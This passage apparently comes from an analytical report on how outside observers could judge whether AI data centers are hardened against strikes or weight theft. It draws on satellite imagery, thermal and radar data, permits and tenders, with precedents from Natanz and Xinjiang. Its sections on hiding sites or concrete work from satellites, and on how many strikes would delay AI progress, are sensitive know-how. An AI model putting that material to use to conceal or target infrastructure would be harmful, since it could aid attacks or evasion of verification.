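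Companies can also split one training run between distant sites. They have a strong commercial reason to, since it may be easier to find 500 MW of power in each of two places than a gigawatt in one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, hardware and distributed training will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for progress beyond the current frontier. If so, there would be less reason to look for one large, decisive site.

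Splitting a run does not automatically make it safer. Suppose each of two sites has a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack, independently of the other. If the run needs both sites, its chance of continuing is

0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent

which is worse than keeping it all in one place. If it can continue on either, the chance is

1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99 percent

although with half the chips gone, the remaining work would take about twice as long. The difference lies in the software and in where the company keeps its checkpoints, neither of which an outsider could see. Two sites with a fast fiber link between them could fit either case.

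A true standby site holds enough chips to take over the work, and either a recent copy of the weights or a quick way to get one. This is the clearest form of wartime redundancy, mainly because it costs so much. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. A standby for a site with 100 MW of IT power would cost about $3.8 billion. Leaving out the servers and networks would reduce that to about $1.2 billion, but the owner would then have to find chips after the attack, when many others might also need them.

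Few companies would leave $2.6 billion of servers and networks idle on standby, particularly since chips become outdated within a few years. A sensible owner would give the standby site less urgent work, such as experiments or a service it could suspend, and switch it to more urgent work in an emergency. From outside, that site would look like any other busy data center. An idle site isn't necessarily a standby either, since it might be waiting for chips, a grid connection or customers.

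### Every extra copy is another thing to steal

A standby site needs the weights, or at least a way to get them quickly, but protecting against theft favors keeping only a few closely guarded copies. To illustrate the trade-off with made-up figures, suppose that over some period each copy has a 2 percent chance of being stolen and a 20 percent chance of being destroyed, and that what happens to one copy does not affect the others.

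| Copies | Chance of at least one theft | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.03% |

The second copy reduces the chance of losing everything by 16 percentage points and adds only 2 points to the chance of a theft. The fifth copy adds nearly as much risk of theft as the second but hardly any protection against loss. An owner who worries about both dangers would probably stop at two or three copies. But the calculation treats all copies as equally exposed. An encrypted disk in a vault, with its key elsewhere, is a poor target for thieves, but it can't resume work. A standby site that can take over within hours needs the key and running chips, so it exposes the weights almost as much as the main site does.

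The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows duplicate sites but makes them awkward to use. A Weight Enclave can't extend beyond one facility, so a standby site needs its own enclave. The company may not connect the two enclaves directly by network, and must use encrypted physical media for large transfers between them.

That rule works better for a standby site than for split training. If a courier left the main site with a new checkpoint every day, an attack would destroy at most about a day's training, because a disk already on the road would survive. But in current methods of split training, the sites exchange updates far more often than a courier could carry them. The drafters concede that the rule may make such training infeasible and suggest, as a speculative alternative, training in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media.

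The conflict can help an observer who knows something about the owner. A company that sells access to a model may already keep copies of its weights in many data centers, so one more copy means very little. A project that follows the SL5 draft has good reason to avoid extra copies. If it still builds a second enclave in another region, with enough chips to take over the main site's work, it is probably worried about losing the main site, though it might fear a fire or an earthquake rather than an attack.

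### How widely commerce already spreads AI computing

A country's computing capacity can be hard to destroy even if no owner has planned for war. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), 13 large American sites held about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by late 2025, an average of little more than 1 percent each.

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long strikes would delay American or Chinese progress toward superintelligence. It combines a forecast of computing growth with Epoch AI's data on how each country's capacity is distributed, then calculates how much later a country would reach a given level of AI after losing a chosen share of that capacity. By a conservative estimate, a multi-year delay would require hitting several dozen targets. Even then, no modeled attack in the last year before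 superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- Companies keep putting most new chips into very large sites, as they do now.
- The country under attack keeps building at the planned pace, with government money if private investors lose their nerve.
- Software keeps improving, at a speed that depends on how much computing power researchers have.
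- Destroyed capacity counts as a share of the national total, no matter how hard it would be to destroy.

The second assumption strongly affects the length of the delay because, if it holds, new capacity soon replaces what is lost. It is also questionable, since an attack could scare off investors and insurers for years. The third relies on a theory of how AI research speeds up, so the delay figures are speculative.

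The number of targets is more reliable because it depends mainly on where the chips are. It includes chip factories, so it overstates how many data centers are involved. But Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, so missing sites could make the true number higher.

The count of several dozen targets is therefore decent evidence that commercial growth disperses capacity by itself. Companies build where they can get power, land and permits quickly, so their data centers end up in many places. Finding AI data centers all over a country doesn't show that anyone dispersed them as a defense.

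Spreading data centers across a country protects a particular project only if the project can move. A lab whose largest training run can fit in only one building could lose months of work even if 98 percent of the country's chips survived. The model treats computing power as interchangeable within each country. In one variant, the government gives the leading lab 90 percent of the surviving capacity, which cancels much of the delay. Moving the work that quickly would require compatible chips, fast networks and a safe copy of the weights, so the real recovery might be slower.

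Governments may also choose to concentrate computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will centralize its computing in clusters of 100,000 or more chips, so that at least one Chinese lab can stay close to its American rivals. An owner short of chips has a strong reason to keep them together, even if that makes them easier to attack.

Dispersal is more informative when the owner gives something up for it. Building five small sites when one large site would have been cheaper and faster needs an explanation, and so does the UAE's plan to spread out what was to be a single campus. The reason may still be a shortage of power, which an observer can check by finding out whether the grid at the original location could have supplied the whole load.

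## Check what satellite images can show

Two cooling yards on opposite sides of a hall are relatively easy to spot in a satellite image. Protection is harder to judge because much of it is thin, indoors or under a roof. What an observer can see depends partly on the camera and partly on how much the builders had covered by the day of the picture.

### Resolution and shadows

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 meters. Images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor can be as sharp as 50 or 30 centimeters. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

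Dividing an object's width by the resolution gives the number of pixels across it:

| Object | At 10 m | At 50 cm | At 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall, 100 m wide | 10 | 200 | 333 |
| Large cooling-tower fan, 5.5 m | 0.6 | 11 | 18 |
| Fragment wall, 2 m thick | 0.2 | 4 | 7 |
| Small chiller fan, 0.9 m | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Concrete vault wall, 20 cm thick | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Steel reinforcing bar, 2.5 cm | under 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

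Analysts usually need several pixels to recognize an object. However, a thin object that contrasts strongly with the ground, such as a power line, can show up even if it is narrower than one pixel.

At 10-meter resolution, an observer can see cleared land, the outline of a large building and perhaps a big pit or spoil heap. Because Sentinel-2 images are free and frequent, Epoch AI uses them to date when land is cleared and when new buildings appear.

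At 50 centimeters, most of a data center's outdoor equipment becomes recognizable. The Federation of American Scientists lists the features to look for:

- **Data halls** are the largest buildings, usually with flat, pale roofs. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.
- **Substations** are gray concrete lots with steel frames and box-shaped transformers.
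- **Gas turbines** have round exhaust stacks and stand in rows, all facing the same way.
- **Backup generators** are long, thin boxes in rows beside the hall, without fans.
- **Cooling towers** stand in blocks with large round fans on top.

Fences, gates, roads and vehicles also show up at this resolution. Chillers are harder to identify because their fans are small, and Epoch AI wants images of 30 centimeters or sharper to count them. The extra sharpness helps more with estimating a site's power than with judging its protection, because a fragment wall is already clear at 50 centimeters and a vault wall's thickness is still less than one pixel at 30 centimeters.

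The list describes the features that make a data center work, and almost none of them are protective. To judge protection, an observer has to look for additions to these features, such as a wall around the transformers or a frame over the chillers.

Shadows show how tall an object is. On level ground:

height = shadow length × tan(sun's elevation)

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 20-meter-high wall casts a 20-meter shadow. In an image with 50-centimeter pixels, that shadow is 40 pixels long, which is enough to easily tell a wall from a strip of paving. But a shadow shows only where the top of a structure is, not how thick the roof is.

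In principle, an analyst could measure a roof's height just before and just after builders pour the concrete, and subtract. If each measurement is off by about one pixel, the difference is uncertain by about 0.7 meters with 50-centimeter pixels and 0.4 meters with 30-centimeter pixels. A roof slab one meter thick might just be detectable, but one half a meter thick probably wouldn't be.

### Revisit time

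A feature visible for only a few weeks is useful only if a satellite photographs it in those weeks. Sentinel-2 passes over most land about every five days, but free high-resolution images are much less regular. The Federation of American Scientists followed a data center under construction in Ajman, UAE, with six such images from May 2024 to August 2025. The first two were 197 days apart, and the next gap was 138 days.

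The table shows the chance that a stage of the work starting on a random day in that period would have appeared in at least one later image.

| Time the work stayed exposed | Chance that an image shows it |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7% |
| 1 month | 28% |
| 2 months | 52% |
| 4 months | 80% |

An observer with these images would probably have missed the construction of a steel cage that took a month to build, although later images would show the finished cage. The observer would also have missed an open roof that was visible for only a month, and later images would not show it.

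Buying images closes many of the gaps. Epoch AI buys both new and archived images, and governments have their own satellites. Clouds can still block any visible-light image, especially in rainy regions. Free maps can also lag behind fast construction. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which used overhead images to confirm the locations of known sites, notes that some facilities may not appear in those images yet.

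### What builders cover up

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, data hall planning, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, outdoor power and cooling equipment, and commissioning. A hardened hall needs its heavy walls, columns and roof early, while the building is open to the sky. Builders normally wait until the roof is on to install the shielding, interior doors and alarms that protect against theft. Satellite images are therefore much more likely to show structural protection against strikes than protection against theft, even if neither is visible once the building is finished.

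The Federation's study suggests that satellite images of a data center's foundations, taken before the roof covers them, may show how the rows of racks will be arranged and so help an analyst estimate the site's capacity. Such images should also help identify hardening, though the study didn't test this. Unusually thick walls or closely spaced columns would suggest that the builders were preparing to support a heavy roof.

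The roof is harder to judge because individual reinforcing bars blur together even at 30-centimeter resolution. A fresh gray surface doesn't prove that the slab is thick, since many ordinary roofs have a thin layer of concrete over a steel deck. The walls and columns are better evidence, but an observer may have only a month or two to see them.

Covered transformers are normally a good sign of concern about strikes, but they can mislead. Substations in hot, dry countries such as the UAE are sometimes indoors to control their temperature, and Epoch AI says Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings. Either could look like a concrete shelter from above. An observer can check by comparing the building with nearby substations and looking for older images that show its walls before the roof went on.

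A satellite image of the campus may leave out a large part of what strike protection has to cover. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 770,000 AI chips, draws power from a dedicated gas plant about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Mississippi. An observer could also wrongly count a substation as part of a data center because it is next door, when it may serve someone else.

### Heat, exhaust and radar

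Thermal satellites record heat instead of reflected sunlight, so they also work at night. The sharpest commercial one is HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026. It started commercial service in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). HotSat-2 has a resolution of 3.5 meters, compared with 100 meters for the thermal camera on the public Landsat 8. A cooling yard 50 meters wide would be about 14 pixels across in a HotSat-2 image and half a pixel across in a Landsat 8 image.

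SatVu's first examples, in *First light, real insight* (2026), were energy plants. The company says that it imaged a Cuban refinery operating two days before the government announced the restart, and that a night image showed an Australian gas plant running at half capacity. SatVu has a product to sell, but the examples are plausible because such plants give off a lot of heat.

Thermal images could show whether a data center is running and which yards are releasing heat. They might also reveal warm air from the vents of a buried hall. They would be less reliable for finding spare cooling. A cold yard could be a backup, but it could just as easily serve chips that haven't been installed yet, and many operators run all their cooling units at partial load instead of switching some off.

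Heat is a poor guide to the thickness of a roof. A bare concrete roof warms and cools more slowly than sheet metal, so the two may look different at night. But the daily cycle of heating and cooling doesn't reach far into concrete. The depth at which the temperature swing has shrunk to about 37 percent of its surface value is

depth = √(diffusivity × period ÷ π) ≈ √(0.0000007 × 86,400 ÷ 3.14) ≈ 0.14 meters

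where diffusivity measures how quickly heat spreads through the material, in square meters per second, and the period is one day in seconds. At 30 centimeters down, only about 12 percent of the swing is left, so a 30-centimeter slab and a one-meter slab would look nearly the same from orbit. Ordinary roof insulation would blur even the difference between concrete and metal.

Exhaust gases are another sign of activity. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA instrument to track rising pollution from the gas plant that serves Colossus 2. Each pixel covered 2 by 4.5 kilometers. That is far too coarse to show a wall, but the method can show that a power plant has started up or stopped.

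Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses, so they can take images at night and through clouds. They would mainly fill the gaps between ordinary images. ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, used radar images to observe missile silos under construction in western China (*China's ICBM Silo Constructions In Hami Area (1)*, 2023). Repeated radar passes can also measure small movements of the ground, which might reveal tunneling. But radar can't penetrate a metal or reinforced-concrete roof, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists the use of radar on data centers as a subject for future research.

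### Aircraft shelters and the halls at Natanz

Analysts have used overhead images for decades to judge how well other kinds of sites are protected. Aircraft shelters are probably the easiest to judge. In *Concrete Sky*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Walton and Shugart (2025) counted more than 3,000 shelters at Chinese military airfields, over twice as many as in the early 2010s. China had more than 650 hardened shelters and almost 2,000 unhardened ones within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait.

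Aircraft shelters are easy to recognize in satellite images mainly because they are so standardized. Each is about the size of an aircraft, stands apart from other buildings beside a taxiway and often belongs to a row of identical ones. TWZ's *Lack Of Hardened Aircraft Shelters Leaves U.S. Airbases Vulnerable To China* (2025) includes a satellite image of 16 under construction at the same time at a single Chinese base. It is also obvious what an airfield is for and why its owner might expect an attack. Even buried shelters can be recognizable. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American airpower think tank, used public images to study concealed, buried shelters at five Chinese airfields near Taiwan.

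Analysts can only guess from satellite images what is inside a building. In AFA's *What Satellite Imagery Can Tell Us About China’s Military Build Up*, an analyst looking at one air base could see 36 hangars but none of the stealth fighters stationed there, and assumed they were indoors.

By itself, a roof over equipment is weak evidence that a data center is hardened. In the Hudson count, about three-quarters of the shelters near Taiwan were unhardened, even though the airfields there expect heavy attack. Unhardened shelters can stop some fragments and hide how many aircraft a base has, but they offer much less protection than hardened ones.

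Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz is a closer match for a data center, because its most valuable equipment fills large halls. An Iranian opposition group revealed the site in August 2002. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, then found an image from that September in commercial archives. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) described two halls of about 190 by 170 meters with very thick walls. US officials quoted in the press said the walls were over two meters thick. In 2003 it was still unclear whether the builders would put further structures on the roofs or cover them with soil.

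Later images settled that. Brannan and Albright (2006), in *New Activities at the Esfahan and Natanz Nuclear Sites in Iran*, set four of them side by side:

1. In September 2002, soil covered both halls, and trucks and rollers were spreading a gray material, possibly cement, on top.
2. By February 2003, the builders were adding what looked like concrete slabs.
3. In June 2003, they were covering the slabs with earth.
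4. By January 2006, the halls and their tunnels had disappeared under the ground.

The roofs were reportedly eight meters below the surface. Anyone who saw only the last image would have missed the layers that made the halls hard to destroy.

Albright and Hinderstein concluded that the enrichment plant was most likely built underground to withstand air attack. They also noted that the shape of the entrance tunnel seemed to protect the plant from a direct bomb hit. An enrichment plant has no obvious commercial reason to be under eight meters of soil and concrete. A similar conclusion about a data center would be harder to reach, because its roof may be heavy to withstand storms or support equipment.

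A newly dug underground data center would need a big pit, large halls and many months of exposed work, which are most of the features that helped analysts interpret images of Natanz. A concrete shelter over a transformer resembles an aircraft shelter in that it stands apart and encloses a machine of known size. But a hardened roof on an ordinary-looking hall has neither advantage, and analysts have few confirmed examples to compare it with.

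Recent construction in Iran also shows that fences and hardening can appear separately. *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* (Albright and Burkhard, 2025) reported a new perimeter around a mountain near Natanz. By itself, the perimeter would show only that someone wanted to keep people out. The mountain already contained deep tunnels, and by February 2026 The Jerusalem Post was reporting that concrete was being added to one of the entrances, with dump trucks and cement mixers at the site. The concrete is much better evidence of concern about bombs than the perimeter is.

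### Finding a site is a different problem

An observer who is good at finding data centers may still be bad at judging how well protected they are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied only how to find them. They judge that sites of about 10 megawatts are mostly detectable if the owner doesn't hide them. Such a site has roughly the computing power of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement.

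The reasoning depends on cooling. A site of this size needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor area but would normally have cooling towers or large chiller plants. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A site with a tenth of the power can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with a hundredth of the power fits in a 12-meter container.

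A small test of a computer program that classifies satellite images supports this. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. The perfect detection rate above 10 megawatts also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program wrongly flagged, because a program that called every building a data center would achieve the same rate.

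Deliberate hiding makes detection much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They estimate a rough ceiling by comparing chip production with known ownership. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest could also be traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

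None of these figures measures how accurately anyone can tell theft protection from strike protection. The program was used to answer a different question and relied on cooling equipment, which every large site needs, so its success doesn't show that anyone can judge roof thickness. Tests on well-known sites would probably also overstate accuracy, because owners who hide a site may be the ones most worried about an attack.

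### Ways to hide a site or its protection

The simplest way to hide a data center is to put it in an ordinary-looking building. Teague and colleagues rank this as easier than building underground or underwater, because the equipment can arrive in normal shipments and the staff attract no attention. If the building is a converted warehouse, old satellite images of its foundations also won't reveal its new use, because they show only a warehouse being built.

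A data center protected against theft is easier to disguise than one protected against attack, because theft protection is mostly indoors. Nets, fragment walls and transformer shelters would make a warehouse conspicuous, and its columns may be too weak to carry a thick concrete roof. A site that relies on disguise is safe from attack only until someone finds it.

Builders can also work under a temporary roof. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, Chinese crews put shelters over missile silos during the most sensitive work and removed them several months later. The shelters hid the silos from satellites, but they also kept fresh concrete from freezing in a region where winter temperatures can fall below −25°C. A temporary roof therefore doesn't prove that anyone is hiding something. Secrecy is a much more likely explanation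 at Natanz and Isfahan, given the sites' history, and The Jerusalem Post says Iran built roofs there to conceal its work.

A data center builder could hide a concrete enclosure from satellites without any unusual structure. The crew could put up a light steel roof first, as at many commercial sites, and then build the enclosure underneath. The deliveries would be harder to hide. Covering a hall of 9,300 square meters with a one-meter slab takes 9,300 cubic meters of concrete, or about 1,160 truckloads of 8 cubic meters each. A 20-centimeter slab takes about 230 truckloads. Spread over two months, the difference is only around 15 trucks a day, which could easily be missed in a single image. An on-site concrete plant would be easier to spot, as it was at Natanz.

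Builders do not always try to hide the work. At Taleghan 2, another Iranian site, the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) saw a concrete shell about half finished over an arched metal roof in December 2025. Large piles of earth nearby suggested that the building would be buried next. This kind of protection has to go on the outside, so it was visible in satellite images even though the roof hid the building's contents.

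An owner could also build underground, but new tunnels leave traces. Deccan Herald quoted an analyst who noticed trails of earth near Natanz that were lighter than the packed road they crossed. An old mine may show no fresh rock, and an observer could mistake any that did appear for ordinary mining. Teague and colleagues expect such sites to have their own power supply, which would avoid a conspicuous grid connection. Heat is harder to hide, unless the owner can release it into a deep lake or fjord.

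Underwater sites are harder to see once they are running. Ordinary cameras can't see a capsule 30 to 35 meters down, and radar gets almost no return from it. Teague and colleagues considered a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. In open coastal water, a current above about 0.17 meters per second would keep surface warming below 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. In a still lake, the surface could warm by roughly 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would be easier to detect.

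Building and maintaining the site would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables the site would need. Large training runs also need frequent hands-on repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly about every three hours.

### Rating the indicators

The ratings below assume images at 50-centimeter resolution, taken about once a month, and an owner who isn't hiding anything. "Usually visible" means an observer can see the feature, which may still have an innocent explanation.

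| Indicator | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, gates and vehicle-search areas | Usually visible | They are large and stay outdoors, but ordinary sites have them too |
| Separate cooling yards | Usually visible | Layout is clear from above, except where cooling equipment is indoors or hidden by the building's design |
| Fragment walls around equipment | Usually visible | A thick wall spans several pixels and casts a shadow, though it may be there for noise or fire |
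| Steel cages over equipment | Usually visible | The frame shows up, even if the mesh doesn't |
| Light netting | Not visible | The strands are far thinner than a pixel, though poles may show |
| Concrete shelters over transformers | Visible only during construction | A finished shelter can look like an ordinary indoor substation |
| Hardened roof over a hall | Visible only during construction | The finished surface hides the thickness of the slab, walls and columns |
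| Earth-covered halls | Visible only during construction | The pit and protective layers disappear, leaving ramps and vents |
| New tunnels in rock | Usually visible | Entrances and spoil heaps remain, but the depth and contents of the halls don't show |
| Halls in an existing mine | Not visible | There may be no new digging, although power or cooling equipment could reveal the site |
| Pipes and cables between yards | Visible only during construction | Builders fill in the trenches |
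| Air-defense radars and launchers | Usually visible | They are large, but may be far from the site or leave between images |
| Jammers and drone sensors | Not visible | Small antennas look like ordinary communications equipment |
| SCIF-grade rooms, shielding and vaults | Not visible | Most of this work follows the roof, though a vault cast early might briefly show as a small concrete box |
| Vetting, two-person rules and data limits | Not visible | They don't change the building |

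## Check permits, tenders and other construction records

Satellite images can't show a shielded door inside a finished building, but designing, ordering and installing that door can each leave a record, as can any official approval of the drawings. Whether an outsider can read these records depends mainly on who regulates the site and whether a government or a private company is paying for the work.

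### What the records contain

Epoch AI uses permits alongside satellite images to study data centers in the United States. Data centers there typically need air, water and building permits, and many local governments put the documents online. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a site with them normally needs an air permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The applications often include blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings.

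Building departments ask how thick the roof is, which air regulators have little reason to do because their concern is exhaust. Building department files can include structural drawings, which would show any blast load the designers allowed for, and floor plans, which might show interlocking doors or a vault. But officials often withhold detailed plans for security reasons, and a public database may contain only a short description and the value of the work.

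Utilities also reveal details of a site's layout. In July 2024, the Memphis utility marked the location of a planned substation on a satellite image of xAI's Colossus site, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An observer who knew this location could watch from the start for walls or a roof around the substation. Grid operators also announce large new customers, and local governments sign tax agreements that can identify a site's owner.

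Public tenders, in which a buyer invites contractors to bid, can be the most detailed records because contractors need to know what to build before they set a price. In 2024, for example, the Iowa Department of Administrative Services sought bids to replace the perimeter fence deterrent system at the state penitentiary and gave expected start and finish dates. Other listings are less detailed. One on ConstructConnect, a commercial database of building projects, mentions an intrusion detection system and window treatments in a $90,000 renovation of an American military building, but leaves the specifications to a separate document.

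Some tenders suggest a concern with secrecy before construction starts. A 2023 US federal notice, *CONSTRUCTION SURVEILLANCE SERVICES and CONSTRUCTION SURVEILLANCE PLAN DEVELOPMENT*, sought a contractor for both services. A similar notice for a data center would be good evidence of concern about planted listening devices, but no evidence of concern about drones.

A blast valve may be the most useful sign of strike protection to find in a purchasing record. It closes an air duct when a pressure wave arrives and does nothing to stop a thief. Refineries buy blast valves for their control rooms, and civil-defense codes can require them in shelters, so the number and size of the valves matter. A staff shelter needs a few small ones, but valves big enough for a generator hall's air supply would suggest that the owner wanted to keep the power on through an attack.

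Concrete orders are harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary hall of 9,300 square meters takes half a cubic meter of concrete per square meter of floor, or 4,650 cubic meters. Making its roof one meter thick instead of 20 centimeters adds 7,440 cubic meters, or 160 percent. But a supplier's records may cover the whole campus. If only one hall in ten has the thick roof, the campus total rises by 16 percent, and deeper foundations could easily account for that increase.

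Job advertisements can reveal staffing and procedures. An employer that needs guards with security clearances, or technicians who have built SCIFs, usually has to say so in the ad. Suppliers like to publicize large orders, though makers of security equipment often have to keep their customers' names secret.

Customs records cover only goods that cross a border. The United States releases import manifests for sea cargo, but importers can ask the government to hide their names. China publishes totals by product instead of individual shipments. The international tariff system puts bunker doors and warehouse doors under the same basic code, so an observer would need a manifest with a detailed description to tell them apart.

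| Record | Who publishes it | Indicators it could reveal | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | State and local regulators | Number, size and layout of generators | Roof thickness and most indoor features |
| Building permit | Local building departments | Entry vestibules, vaults, thick roofs, blast loads, excavation | Detailed plans |
| Utility filing | Utilities, grid operators and their regulators | Substation locations, second power feeds | Customers' names, detailed grid drawings |
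| Public tender | Governments and state-owned companies | Shielded doors, blast valves, alarms, concrete shelters | Classified specifications, private purchases |
| Job advertisement | Owners and contractors | Cleared guards, SCIF builders, tunneling crews | The exact site |
| Supplier announcement | Equipment makers and builders | Shielded doors, blast valves, prefabricated vaults | The customer's name |
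| Customs data | Customs agencies and commercial data sellers | Imported doors, valves and shielding panels | Domestic goods, much air cargo |
| Company statement | Owners and builders | Capacity, number of halls, start dates | Nearly all protective features |

### The United States, China, the Gulf and Russia

An outsider can learn a lot about the power supply of a private American site but very little about what its owner buys. The Clean Air Act doesn't let companies keep their emissions data secret, but they don't have to publish orders for shielded racks. Epoch AI also found that some local governments put no permits online and that published plans can go out of date.

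Chinese state-owned companies and local governments publish many of their tenders, and commercial websites collect them. Bloomberg used tenders, investment approvals and company filings to trace plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in over 36 data centers, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. Private purchases are harder to trace. TechNode (2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, but Bloomberg's sources for this were unnamed.

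The Federation of American Scientists groups the UAE and Saudi Arabia with China as countries with low transparency. For its study of Ajman, in the UAE, it compared images with the builder's announcements, because American-style permits are hard to find in the Gulf. Commercial databases may help a little. According to World Construction Network, GlobalData follows more than 220,000 large construction projects. Its entry for a computing center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, lists 97,000 square meters of data rooms and 22,000 racks, which would help in estimating the size of the site but not the thickness of its roof.

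Russia has a central website for state procurement, but since 2022 the government has let many buyers keep their contracts secret. Its customs service also stopped publishing detailed trade statistics that year. Yandex, whose data centers Ukraine struck in October, is a private company, so its purchases would not normally appear on the procurement site. Outsiders have learned about Russian operators' new defenses mainly from the press.

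How much is published about a site may depend as much on who pays for it as on which country it is in. A state telecom company in China, for example, may publish more about its purchases than a private AI company in the United States.

### Ajman and Memphis

Khazna, the builder of the Ajman data center, announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A satellite image from the day before confirms this, showing the outline of the site and freshly disturbed earth.

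Khazna's next announcement, on April 21, 2025, was less reliable. It said the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 had shown unfinished foundations, and later images showed that the steel was only nearing completion in late August, with part of the foundation still exposed. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures".

Khazna also pushed back its schedule. In October 2024, it expected the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to finish an initial phase in December 2026. The Federation considers the later date more realistic, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build.

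This kind of error could mislead someone trying to judge a roof. An observer who believed the April announcement might have stopped buying images, thinking the best chance to see the walls and columns was nearly over, but the building stayed open for at least another four months.

In Memphis, the records understated how many gas turbines xAI had on its site. According to the Federation, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but an aerial survey in spring 2025 found 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. By July 2025 it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

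The Federation calls the extra turbines a clear violation, but their legal status was in dispute at the time. Local officials had treated temporary turbines as exempt from permits for up to 364 days, while environmental groups argued that the Clean Air Act allowed no such exemption. Some equipment may not need a permit, so an observer can't assume that every visible turbine beyond the permitted number is illegal.

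A complete set of permits could also miss the lightest measures against strikes. A large concrete shelter would normally need a building permit in the United States, but netting or stone-filled baskets might not.

Records are most useful when several independent ones describe the same thing. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power capacity per building at the OpenAI data center in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Finding six independent sources on the thickness of a roof would be much harder.

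### Reading security features in Xinjiang's tenders

The closest precedent for judging security from procurement records concerns internment camps in Xinjiang, in western China. In early 2018, the Chinese government denied that it was detaining Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in re-education camps. Zenz (2018), in *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang*, used the government's own documents to show that the camps existed. The documents included 73 procurement and construction bids worth about 682 million yuan (roughly $108 million), nearly all issued since March 2017.

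Many of the bids required walls, fences, barbed wire, reinforced doors and windows, access controls, watchtowers and rooms for armed police. One required cameras that left "no dead angles". The Jamestown Foundation's *Table 1* lists the bids, which include security doors, handheld scanners and an access-card system for one facility, a 2.37 million yuan monitoring system for another, and 24,000 yuan worth of curtains for a third.

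Job advertisements supported the same conclusion. The city of Karamay sought 110 people for its re-education centers and 248 police officers for the centers and police stations. Advertisements for teachers often required no teaching background and listed army or police service as preferred.

Agence France-Presse found similar evidence when it examined more than 1,500 public documents. SupChina's *Cuffs, cattle prods, and textbooks in Xinjiang* (2018) quotes the agency's finding that one local department in charge of the supposed schools had bought 2,768 police batons, 550 electric cattle prods and 1,367 pairs of handcuffs. The South China Morning Post's *China calls Xinjiang camps training centres, but government’s own documents say otherwise* reports that the centers in Kashgar prefecture had to take "escape prevention" measures that also applied to prisons.

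These purchases were informative because officials said the buildings were vocational schools, which don't need watchtowers. A tender for fences, cameras, strong doors and access cards would reveal very little about a data center, which has ordinary reasons to buy them. Blast valves or concrete shelters over the chillers would reveal more, because a data center has fewer ordinary reasons to buy those.

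The tenders also covered only part of the camp system, as Zenz acknowledged. Later in 2018, researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute tried to match the tenders to places on the map. According to The Strategist, the institute's commentary site, they combined tenders, press reports and satellite images of 28 camps, whose total size had grown by 465 percent since early 2016. They also checked whether the sites could instead be prisons, drug rehabilitation centers or genuine training centers.

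The institute's later satellite work located more than 380 suspected camps, according to The Strategist's *Uncovering China’s Muslim gulag*. That is over 40 percent more than earlier counts, according to The China Project's *380 detention camps identified in Xinjiang, showing continued mass incarceration* (2020). If each of Zenz's 73 bids had concerned a different camp, they would have covered fewer than one in five of these camps. Some bids covered several facilities, but an observer who relied on tenders alone would still have missed most of the camps.

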